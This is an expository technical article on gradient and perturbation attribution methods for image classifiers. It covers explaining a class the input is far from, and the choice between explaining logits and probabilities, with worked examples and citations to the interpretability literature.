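# Gradient and Perturbation Explanations When the Input Is Far from the Class Being Explained

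## Explaining a class the input does not belong to

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning classifier's output by giving each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, the income line on a loan form) a number for how much it counts for or against a given class. For an image, people usually draw these numbers as a heatmap called a saliency map. Users mostly ask about the class the classifier picked, but they can ask about any other. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph "dog", a user can ask which parts of the photograph count for or against "cat".

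Explaining "cat" for a photograph of a dog is harder than explaining "dog". Common attribution methods examine the classifier at the photograph and at altered copies of it, and the photograph can be far from anything the classifier would label "cat".

### Who asks, and why

Developers may ask about a class the model did not predict when they debug an error. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier used the snow regardless of what the animal looked like, so it labeled a wolf without snow as a husky. A developer would naturally ask what counted against "wolf" in that photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the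 classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with LIME explanations. The number who named snow as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The students saw the same photographs twice, so a second look may account for some of the change, though probably not for most of it.

Doctors have a similar use for the question. In another example from the same paper, a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache counting for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counting against it. A doctor who suspects something else would want the same kind of list for the other diagnosis. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM and heard that explanations are critical when an output is disagreeable, unexpected or unfamiliar. One of the 20, who worked on a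 clinical decision-support tool, thought users who want to guard against their own biases may want to see "both positive and negative evidence". This evidence is second-hand, because the practitioners were speaking for their users.

Then there is the applicant whose loan a classifier has refused. The class in question is "approve", and the applicant wants to know what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give the example of whether a higher credit score would alter the predicted probability of default. The law has an interest here as well. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as a case where legislation already establishes a right to an explanation, and they find it hard to imagine that local attribution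 methods in their current form would be appropriate under it. (They are computer scientists, and they note that the debate over how to read such laws is still going on.)

Liao and colleagues also compiled a bank of questions that users ask AI systems, with separate entries for "why", "why not" and "how to be that", and matched the questions to explanation methods. They matched saliency methods only to "why". They matched "why not" and "how to be that" mostly to methods that look for features or examples that would change the prediction. On that view, a saliency method is the wrong choice for a question about "cat", although it will still produce a map.

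### Scores and classes

A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$ and computes one raw score for each class, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}}$$

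Suppose there are only three classes, and the photograph gets logits of 6 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "car". The exponentials are about 403, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%.

The predicted class, here "dog", is the class with the highest score, which is also how *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) defines it. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The chosen class, here "cat", is the one the user asks about. Every other class is a rival class, and the most important rival is usually the predicted class, because the model predicted it instead of the chosen class.

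Ribeiro and colleagues gave an early example of explanations for several chosen classes. They took a photograph to which Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 32% for "electric guitar", 24% for "acoustic guitar" and 21% for "Labrador", and explained each class separately. The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" pointed to the fretboard. This is an easy case because all three classes were serious candidates, with only 11 percentage points between the first and the third. In a network with 1,000 classes, the average class gets a probability of 0.1%.

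### Gradients and perturbations

The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each feature of the input. Each slope says how fast the score would rise if that feature alone went up by a tiny amount. Christoph Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the recipe: run the image through the network, pick the class of interest, compute the gradient of its score with respect to the pixels by backpropagation, and draw the result. The justification is that a smooth function looks like a straight line from close enough up. Near the photograph $x_0$, the score of class $c$ is roughly

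$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + w^\top (x - x_0),$$

where $w$ is the gradient at $x_0$. If the slope for "cat" at some pixel is positive, making that pixel slightly brighter raises the "cat" score, and if it is negative, the score falls. Nothing in the recipe requires $c$ to be the predicted class. Nor does it fix what the score is: Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, allow $S_c$ to be either the logit or the softmax probability.

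Perturbation methods change part of the input, run the classifier again and record how the score changes, so they need neither gradients nor access to the inside of the network. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time. A patch counts as evidence for "cat" if covering it lowers the "cat" score, and as evidence against if covering it raises the score. If covering the dog's long muzzle raises "cat" from 1.8% to 5%, the muzzle counts as evidence against "cat". LIME covers many random combinations of patches and fits a linear model to the resulting scores as a local surrogate for the classifier. These methods take more computation than a gradient because every altered copy needs its own run through the network. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of the Inception network with LIME took around ten minutes.

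### What "far from the class" can mean

The claim that the dog photograph is far from "cat" could mean at least three things, and people who write about explanations do not always say which they mean.

An input is far from a class in score if the classifier gives the class a very low probability, such as 1.8%, or a logit well below that of the predicted class, such as four below the logit for "dog". Both are easy to read from the classifier's output.

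An input is far from a class in input space if even the nearest input that the classifier assigns to the class is distant. In symbols, the distance is

$$d_c(x) = \min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{over all } x' \text{ that the classifier assigns to } c.$$

Günther and colleagues use a version of this for two classes. They look for the smallest change $v$ that flips the label, so every input closer to $x$ than $\|v\|$ has the same label as $x$. With many classes, the search has to specify the label $c$, because the smallest change that alters the label might produce "wolf" instead. The smallest distance is also hard to compute. Günther and colleagues point out that practical algorithms only search around $x$ until they find an input with a different label. The distance to that input is only an upper bound, and a much closer input with a different label may exist.

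An input can also be far from a class's data, meaning that it is unlike the examples of that class. For a cat class, this distance depends on how similarity is measured and which collection of cat photographs is used for comparison, and it stays the same if the classifier is replaced.

These senses can easily disagree, as score and input space show. Nielsen and colleagues describe how malicious changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can drastically change a network's decision. An attacker can also choose which class the network will predict, by making a targeted adversarial example. A dog photograph can therefore have a tiny "cat" probability and still be very close in input space to an image that the classifier labels "cat".

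An input can be close to a class by score but far from it by resemblance to the class's data. Molnar gives the example of a photograph of an octopus on the ocean floor, which the network VGG-16 labeled "eel" with a probability of 70%. The photograph has a high score for "eel" but does not look much like a photograph of an eel. The wolf without snow is the reverse case, since the picture shows a real wolf but "wolf" has a losing score. However, the picture is unlike the training images of wolves, which all had snow in the background, so its distance from the class depends on which collection of wolf images it is compared with.

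The smallest change that gets a refused loan application approved might produce a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment. The original application is then close in input space to the region that the classifier approves, but neither it nor the altered version necessarily resembles the applications of people who actually get loans. This is a known problem with counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that a classifier assigns to a requested class. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) cites a 2019 finding by Laugel and colleagues that counterfactuals run a high risk of lying far from any real data point.

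So an input may score low for a class that small changes would lead the model to predict, or score high without having the class's usual features.

### Fidelity, and to which inputs

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the classifier's behaviour, and it has a definite value only once we specify the inputs on which the two have to match. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation must correspond to the classifier's behaviour in the vicinity of the input. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) make the vicinity explicit by treating a gradient explanation as a pair, a small ball around the input and a linear classifier that should match the original classifier inside it. A saliency map shows only the linear part, so the user has to guess the ball's radius.

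Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that the two families of probe have more in common than it seems. Write $f$ for the classifier's score, $g$ for a simple model, here a linear one, and $\mathcal{Z}$ for a distribution of alterations $\xi$ to the input $x_0$. An explanation is then the simple model with the smallest average error $\ell$ over the altered copies:

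$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Eight well-known methods fit this formula and differ only in how they alter the input and how they measure error. The plain gradient alters the input with random noise whose size shrinks to zero. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies, keeps the noise at a fixed size. Occlusion and LIME switch off parts of the input, and LIME gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original.

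In the dog example, the altered copies show the dog with added grain or grey patches. The formula does not use the chosen class to select these copies. A linear model could match the "cat" score on every copy, and so have perfect fidelity, even if the classifier labels none of them "cat".

A simple model that matches the classifier near one input will also match it further away if the classifier is linear, but in general there is no guarantee. Han and colleagues prove that for any explanation with a small error on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the classifier and the best simple model for the whole input space. They conclude that looking for the "best" explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile.

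Günther and colleagues reach a harsher result from another direction, which a toy function helps explain. Let $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$. This function stays within 0.01 of the line $y = x$, so for practical purposes it just goes up. But its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between $-9$ and $11$. Someone given the slope at one point learns about the wiggle and nothing about the line. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the classifier could still be. They prove that the gradient is not informative if all one knows is that the function is differentiable and bounded. It becomes informative if one also knows that the function has gentle slopes and little curvature, or that the explanation holds throughout a region and not only at the point. Real classifiers presumably fall somewhere in between, and the theorem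 does not determine where.

Nielsen and colleagues define fidelity differently. They say a method has high fidelity if removing the features it ranks highly greatly reduces the network's performance. This definition also refers to a set of inputs, the ones with features removed.

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) raises a more serious objection. In its example, a credit model has learnt to give everyone from some ethnic group a low score, and most people from that group in the dataset have low incomes. A surrogate that uses income and ignores ethnicity may match the model's outputs very well, which makes a biased model look fair. Potyka and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust approximation accuracy as a measure of faithfulness. It can equally be read as a warning about the set of inputs used to measure accuracy. The surrogate would go wrong on applications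 where the group changes and the income stays the same, but those applications are rare in the data, and Potyka and colleagues note that sampling from the data distribution makes the problem worse.

### Describing the classifier and reaching the class

A reader can judge a saliency map for "cat" by two different standards. The local question is whether the map describes the classifier's behavior near the photograph. The membership question is whether the map shows what changes to the photograph would make the classifier assign it to "cat". Adversarial examples show that the classifier can assign an altered photograph to "cat" even when it doesn't look like a cat to people.

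The gradient does very well on the local question. Potyka and colleagues call an attribution locally faithful if a small enough increase in any feature with a positive score raises the probability of the class, and a small enough increase in any feature with a negative score lowers it. They show that for smooth classifiers on continuous data, no method offers stronger guarantees of this kind than the gradient. The guarantee is limited, though, because the definition lets the step size depend on the input and be arbitrarily small.

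An example from Fokkema and colleagues shows that a gradient can correctly describe a classifier's local behavior without showing how to get an input into the class. A website checks the contrast of profile pictures. It takes the average brightness $b$ of the background and the average brightness $p$ of the person, and accepts the picture if $(b - p)^2$ reaches a threshold. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.04, so that $b$ and $p$ must differ by at least 0.2. A picture with $b = 0.6$ and $p = 0.5$ fails. The slope of the score is $2(b - p) = 0.2$ for the background and $-0.2$ for the person, so following the gradient means lightening the background and darkening the person, which increases the contrast. A picture with $b = p = 0.5$ has no contrast and must change more to be accepted, but both slopes are zero, so the saliency map is zero everywhere. The map is correct,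 because a tiny change to the picture barely changes the score, but it doesn't show the user how to get the picture accepted.

Fokkema and colleagues formalize the membership question as a property they call recourse sensitivity. It assumes the user can move the input by at most a distance $\delta$. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points toward an input within that distance that would satisfy the user, whenever such an input exists.

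Recourse sensitivity conflicts with another property people want, that similar inputs get similar explanations. In the profile picture example, suppose the user can shift the difference $b - p$ by at most 0.2. If it starts at 0.01, only a lighter background (relative to the person) gets the picture accepted, since that takes a shift of 0.19 and the opposite direction takes 0.21. If it starts at $-0.01$, only the opposite direction works. The advice has to switch direction somewhere between these two nearly identical pictures, and it cannot pass smoothly through zero, because the user can still reach an accepted picture from a difference of exactly 0. The theorem in the paper generalises this result. For any reasonable way of measuring what the user wants, there is a continuous classifier for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

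The definition has a gap for distant classes, because any attribution meets it when no satisfying input lies within $\delta$. Fokkema and colleagues reason that no explanation could help a user in this position. That makes sense for an applicant who cannot double their income, but less sense for the developer with the dog photograph, who wants to understand the score rather than turn the dog into a cat.

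The difference between the two questions also affects which methods can fairly be compared. *Why Not Other Classes?* does not compare its method at length with other contrastive methods, which explain why one class and not another. According to the *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), the researchers argued in peer review that many of those methods address "how to change the instance to other classes?", while theirs explains why the input was assigned to this class and not the others. The peer reviewers accepted this defence, partly because many of the other methods could not handle high-resolution images.

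Looking further from the input can make an explanation method unreliable on local questions without settling the question of class membership. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that purely local methods may fail a user who is interested in a change that goes beyond the input's neighbourhood. But they also studied methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that compare the input with a distant baseline, such as an all-black image, and divide the difference in score among the features so that the shares add up to it. They prove that, for rich enough classes of models, the output of such a method cannot guarantee a user better than random guessing even on simple local questions, like whether raising a feature raises the score. This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, so a particular network may behave better. They recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know, then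 running the classifier many times on inputs relevant to that question.

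## Whether to explain the logit or the probability of a class

A gradient or occlusion map can explain either the logit or the probability of the chosen class, and practice varies even within a single method. Grad-CAM, for example, makes a coarse heatmap by weighting a network's internal feature maps according to the gradient of a class score. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, note that the original description of Grad-CAM uses logits, while some implementations use probabilities. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated. The choice matters a great deal for a class far from the input, because the same feature can raise the class's logit and lower its probability, or the reverse.

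### Three scores and their gradients

The log-probability is a third candidate. It follows from the softmax formula by taking logarithms:

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

The gradient of the last term is $\sum_k e^{z_k} \nabla z_k$ divided by $\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. So

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k .$$

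The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so multiplying by $p_c$ gives the gradient of the probability:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k \Big)$$

*ECSEL* (2026) derives the same identity for proportional changes in the features. It explains that increasing a feature raises the probability of a class only when the feature's slope for that class exceeds the probability-weighted average slope over all classes.

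A classifier might give a photograph logits of 8 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "car", which correspond to probabilities of about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.03%. If brightening a certain pixel raises the "dog" logit at a rate of 3 and the "cat" logit at a rate of 1, and does not change the "car" logit, the probability-weighted average of these rates is about 2.99, almost all of it from "dog". The log-probability of "cat" therefore changes at a rate of $1 - 2.99 = -1.99$, and its probability at a rate of $0.0025 \times (-1.99)$, or about $-0.005$. A saliency map would mark this pixel as evidence for "cat" if it were made from the logit, but as evidence against "cat" if it were made from the probability.

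The factor $p_c$ in front of the bracket shrinks the probability gradient toward zero for a far class. If the logit of a class is 20 below the highest logit, its probability is at most about two in a billion. That is less than the smallest positive number in the standard half-precision format, so a program using that format returns a gradient of exactly zero.

With enough numerical precision, a heatmap scaled to its own largest value looks the same for the probability and the log-probability, because the shrinkage factor is the same for every pixel. The factor matters when a method adds up gradients from several inputs, because inputs with a higher $p_c$ then count for more. Lerma and Lucas compared the two scores on VGG19, an image network. As expected from the identity, they could barely see a difference in their Grad-CAM example but did see one with RSI Grad-CAM, which collects gradients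 at a series of images between a baseline and the input.

The log-probability gradient loses the factor $p_c$ and so survives for a far class. It vanishes at the other extreme, as becomes clear when the two terms that contain $\nabla z_c$ are grouped:

$$\nabla \log p_c = (1 - p_c) \Big( \nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_c} \nabla z_k \Big)$$

The new bracket is the weighted contrast from *Why Not Other Classes?*, which sets the chosen class against its rivals. For "cat" the factor $1 - p_c$ is 0.998, so the log-probability gradient is close to the full difference between the "cat" gradient and the "dog" gradient. For "dog" the factor is 0.003, and hardly anything remains. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that random effects of training can easily dominate gradients this small. (They write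 about the gradient of the training loss, which for the correct class is the log-probability gradient with its sign reversed.)

### Covering the dog's head

Occlusion makes the disagreement easier to see because it compares scores rather than slopes. Suppose covering the dog's head changes the three logits from 8, 2 and 0 to 2, 1.5 and 0.

| Score for "cat" | Whole photograph | Head covered | Change |
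|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1.5 | down by 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.0025 | 0.35 | up about 140-fold |
| Log-probability | −6.00 | −1.05 | up by 4.95 |

The dog's head is weak evidence for "cat" when we explain the logit, perhaps because it has fur, ears and two eyes, but strong evidence against "cat" when we explain the probability.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The change in the logit shows whether the network's score for "cat" went up or down, regardless of the other classes, while the change in the probability shows whether the classifier moved toward "cat" over the other classes. Here the probability of "cat" rose sharply because the "dog" logit fell by 6 while the "cat" logit fell by only 0.5. The log-probability also takes the other classes into account, but it measures the change as a ratio, which suits a class that starts at a quarter of a percent.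 Someone who asks why the classifier did not say "cat" presumably wants to know about the dog's head, and the "cat" logit does not show the head's role.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) drew this distinction in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, using a more careful form of occlusion that fills each patch with content sampled to fit the surrounding pixels. They point out that the probability of a class can drop because there is less evidence for it or because another class has become more likely. In one photograph, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. Their logit maps looked alike, since similar features identify every kind, but their probability maps differed and showed that the ears decided between the three. In another photograph, which the network correctly labeled "cockatoo", parts of the bird's body counted against that class. Zintgraf and colleagues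 think the network most likely treated them as evidence for the runner-up, "white wolf".

They measured changes in probability as changes in log-odds, $\log_2 \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$. The dog's head contributes about −7.8 to "cat", and the negative sign means that it is evidence against the class.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar contrast for a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The method masks the image with each of the network's feature maps, runs the network on the masked copies and weights each map by the resulting class score. With logits as weights, the heatmap for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals. With softmax values, it separated them. In another image, VGG-16 gave "bull mastiff" 49.6% and "tiger cat" 0.2%, and the softmax version still located the cat. However, class probabilities may not have made the difference, because the paper's pseudocode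 starts from logits and applies the exponential across the masked copies, not across the classes. Both pictures also contained a cat, which makes the task easier than explaining "cat" for a picture with only a dog.

For Grad-CAM, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proves that the same separation comes from the softmax over classes. Write $E_c$ for the heatmap that Grad-CAM makes from the logit of class $c$, before it discards negative values. The heatmap made from the probability is then

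$$p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k (E_c - E_k).$$

This is the gradient identity applied to heatmaps. If the logit map for "cat" also highlights the dog, subtracting the "dog" map removes that region. The "dog" map is subtracted at nearly full weight when "dog" has most of the probability, as it does when "cat" scores far below it.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret have a more basic objection to explaining a single logit. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit. The softmax becomes

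$$\frac{e^{z_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)} e^{z_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}} = p_c(x),$$

so every probability stays the same for every input. Each logit gradient, however, changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, $\nabla g$ can draw almost any pattern on the saliency map. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every image in the world and have completely different logit maps. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. The gradients of the probability and the log-probability are safe from this, because $\nabla g$ enters the bracket once through $\nabla z_c$ and once through the weighted average, and the two cancel.

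The same argument applies to occlusion. Let $g$ be 0 for the whole photograph and 1 for the version with the dog's head covered. The logits after covering are 3, 2.5 and 1 instead of 2, 1.5 and 0, and the probability of "cat" is still 0.35. But covering the head now raises the "cat" logit by 0.5, whereas without $g$ it lowered it by 0.5. Judged by the logit, the head has changed from evidence for "cat" to evidence against it, even though the classifier makes exactly the same decisions.

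In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas made such a change to a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They set $g$ to 10 times the sum, across all channels, of the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The network's probabilities did not change, and neither did the Grad-CAM heatmaps made from them. The heatmaps made from logits highlighted the top-left corner, both for the soccer ball in a photograph and for "maze", a class for which the original network's heatmap followed lines drawn on the grass. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could plant such a change in a public model to undermine confidence in it, and that users would have trouble noticing because the outputs are the same.

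*Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes a shift that needs no extra component because it is in the ordinary weights of the last layer. Adding the same constant to the weights that connect one feature to all the classes leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes that feature brighter in the heatmap. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already proposed correcting for this by subtracting from each weight the average of that feature's weights over all classes. A feature that contributes equally to every class then gets a contribution of zero.

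It is less clear how often large shifts arise by accident. Lerma and Lucas think it conceivable, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which are the same in both networks. Ordinary training restricts such shifts more than the algebra does, at least in the last layer. Each step of plain gradient descent changes the weight between a feature and class $k$ in proportion to $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $p_k$ and the $t_k$ each add up to 1, so these changes add up to zero over the classes. The feature's average weight therefore stays at its random starting value, which is normally small. A network trained this way is unlikely to have a shift as large as the one in the altered VGG19.

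An individual logit is a poor guide to why a network chose "dog" over "cat". If the weights average roughly zero across the classes, the logit for "cat" is roughly the "cat" score minus the average score of all classes. In a network with 1,000 classes, "dog" makes up only a thousandth of that average, although it may be the only plausible alternative to "cat".

### Logits as densities

The shift argument leaves a puzzle. If logit gradients can be arbitrary, why do they so often pick out sensible parts of an image? Srinivas and Fleuret's answer is that a classifier's logits can also describe how common different images are within each class. They define a joint probability density over images and classes,

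$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Computing the probability of a class given an image from this density gives back the softmax formula exactly. If all classes are equally common, the logit $z_c(x)$ is the logarithm of the density of $x$ among images of class $c$, up to a constant. Its gradient points toward images that are more typical of the class according to the network's implied model. Adding $g$ to every logit changes which images the model treats as common, but it does not change which class they belong to.

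On this reading, the logit gradient for "cat" at the dog photograph shows which small changes would make the picture more typical of cats. That is close to what a user might want to know about a far class, if the implied model resembles real cat photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look sensible to the extent that it does.

To test it, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tried to strengthen or weaken the resemblance. They strengthened it with score matching, a technique that fits the slopes of a model's log-density to those of the data. Since it needs only slopes, the unknown constant $Z$ drops out. In this case, it means adding the following quantity to the training loss, averaged over the training images:

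$$\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla^2 z_c(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} \|\nabla z_c(x)\|^2$$

The first term measures curvature, and the second measures the size of the gradient. Both are low when real images sit at the peaks of the density. A second network was trained with "anti-score-matching", which increases the curvature term instead, and a third was trained with only a penalty on large gradients.

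As one check, Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs and repeatedly followed the gradient of a class's logit. They then tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the class in the resulting images.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
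| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They also tested the gradients as explanations. They replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked least relevant with the image's mean value, then measured the network's remaining accuracy. The networks trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty did best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. Part of this difference could arise because some networks are less affected by altered images, so they repeated the test on the ordinary network alone, using each of the four networks' gradients to choose the pixels. The same gradients did best and worst. Those from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the ordinary network's irrelevant pixels better than its own gradients did.

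The results fit the hypothesis, but they don't establish that the density is responsible. The gradient penalty gave the best score for generated images even though it does not train a density model, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret. Smoothness alone might explain much of the improvement. The differences are also noisy. When Srinivas and Fleuret varied one setting of the score matching and held the other fixed, the recognition rate moved between 64% and 86% while the network's accuracy stayed between 73% and 76%. The 7-point gap between score matching and the gradient penalty is smaller than that 22-point spread, but the collapse to 16% is outside the range.

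The density implied by an ordinary network also looks odd, since Srinivas and Fleuret found that it was higher for images with added noise than for the real ones. If that carries over to other classes, some of what makes the dog photograph "more typical of cats" will be noise. Srinivas and Fleuret usually used the gradient for an image's target class, so their experiments don't show how well the density reading holds for a class far from the image.

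They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only on networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. They also recommend that anyone who tests a saliency map by deleting pixels measure the change in probability or accuracy. Measuring the change in the logit checks the map against the implied density, not against the classifier's decisions.

### What is left of the case for logits

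An old reason for using logits is that they keep other classes out of the explanation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which introduced gradient saliency maps for image networks, also generated images that maximise the score of a class. It used logits because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. This makes sense for producing a picture of what the network associates with "cat", but it is a weaker reason to use logits when explaining a decision, because the decision depends on the other classes' scores too.

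The shift argument further weakens the case for explaining the logit, because two networks can make identical decisions while giving different amounts of evidence for "cat" alone. A developer who wants to know how a particular network computes its "cat" score can still look at the logit. Lerma and Lucas describe the same divide as a choice between treating the logits as the real output, with the probabilities as a convenient display, and treating the logits as an intermediate step. They favour the second view because the usual training loss compares probabilities with the correct answer.

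The other main reason to explain the logit is saturation, which means that the class score has flattened out near the input and its gradient has become tiny. *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses logits rather than log-probabilities because the gradient of the log-probability nearly vanishes for confident predictions, as the factor $1 - p_c$ implies. The method classifies inputs that combine several kinds of data, such as images and tables, when some of the data are missing. It fills the gaps, then scores each piece of the input by estimating how much the logit of the predicted class would change if a vector of zeros replaced that piece. The classifier then gives less weight to pieces with low scores.

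This reason applies to "dog" but not to "cat". In the example photograph, a small increase in the "dog" logit raises the log-probability of "dog" by only 0.3% as much, while a small increase in the "cat" logit raises the log-probability of "cat" by 99.8% as much. *GAUGE* always scores the predicted class, so a case like "cat" never arises. It also uses its scores to improve predictions, which doesn't require them to be faithful explanations. Replacing the scores with random numbers lowered the average result on six benchmarks from 85.6 to 84.3 out of 100.

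Even for the predicted class, one can explain the log-odds, which Zintgraf and colleagues used, instead of the probability or a single logit. The gradient of the log-odds has neither the factor $p_c$ nor the factor $1 - p_c$, and adding $g$ to every logit leaves the log-odds unchanged.

Saturation that arises earlier in the network remains whether the explanation targets the logit or the probability. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example with two inputs and no softmax, where the output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output.

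Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found the same in Google's Inception network. They took 30 random ImageNet photographs and brightened each one gradually from black to its normal intensity. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, usually by about a fifth of full brightness, even when it ended well below 1. The logit of the top class and the activations of the intermediate layers levelled off too. As a result, a saliency map can highlight areas that don't support the class. For one photograph of a camera, the network gave "reflex camera" a probability of 0.994, but the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability to 0.997.

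Direct comparisons of the two scores have reached conflicting conclusions. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. For Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, they consider probabilities the only option, since the method is supposed to give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities and Integrated Gradients-type methods did better with logits, while the results of plain gradient methods fluctuated considerably between the two. The benchmark uses backdoored networks, in which a planted pattern triggers a particular prediction, so its results probably apply better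 to explanations of the predicted class than to explanations of a class with a probability of 0.25%.

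## Why the gradient can mislead far from the class

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010) proposed the gradient for explaining single predictions of any classifier. It also described cases where the gradient vanishes or points away from the class in question. Both problems appear in the paper's December 2009 preprint, four years before researchers applied gradient saliency maps to image networks.

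### Explanation vectors

Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation vector of an input $x_0$ as the gradient of the probability that the input does *not* belong to its predicted class $\hat c$:

$$\zeta(x_0) = \nabla P(Y \neq \hat c \mid X = x)\,\big|_{x = x_0}$$

A positive entry in the vector means that slightly increasing that feature makes the predicted class less likely. Because the class probabilities add up to 1, the vector is the sum of the probability gradients of all the other classes, so it does not single out a chosen class. For a dog photograph, it might mostly show which changes make "wolf" more likely and show little about "cat". With only two classes, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other, and Baehrens and colleagues then use the gradient of one class's probability directly.

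These vectors can be very informative where the classifier has plenty of data. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, then averaged its gradients over 4,512 others. They described each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but not if it is a steroid, and the epoxide gradients were accordingly close to zero for steroids.

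The gradient gives no direction where the probability is flat. In one example from Baehrens and colleagues, three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. At the center of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero. The researchers suggest looking at the second derivatives instead. These show that the horizontal position matters, but not whether to go left or right, since either direction leads to the other class. If the probability is flat over a whole region, the second derivatives are zero too and don't help.

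The gradient can also point the wrong way. A support vector machine scores an input by its similarity to the training points $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) + b$$

With a common choice of $k$, each training point's contribution to the score follows a bell curve, fading with distance. Baehrens and colleagues show an example with two clusters on a line, one for each class, where the score returns to zero on the far side of each cluster. If an input lies beyond the negative cluster, moving it further out can raise its score, so the slope there points away from the positive class.

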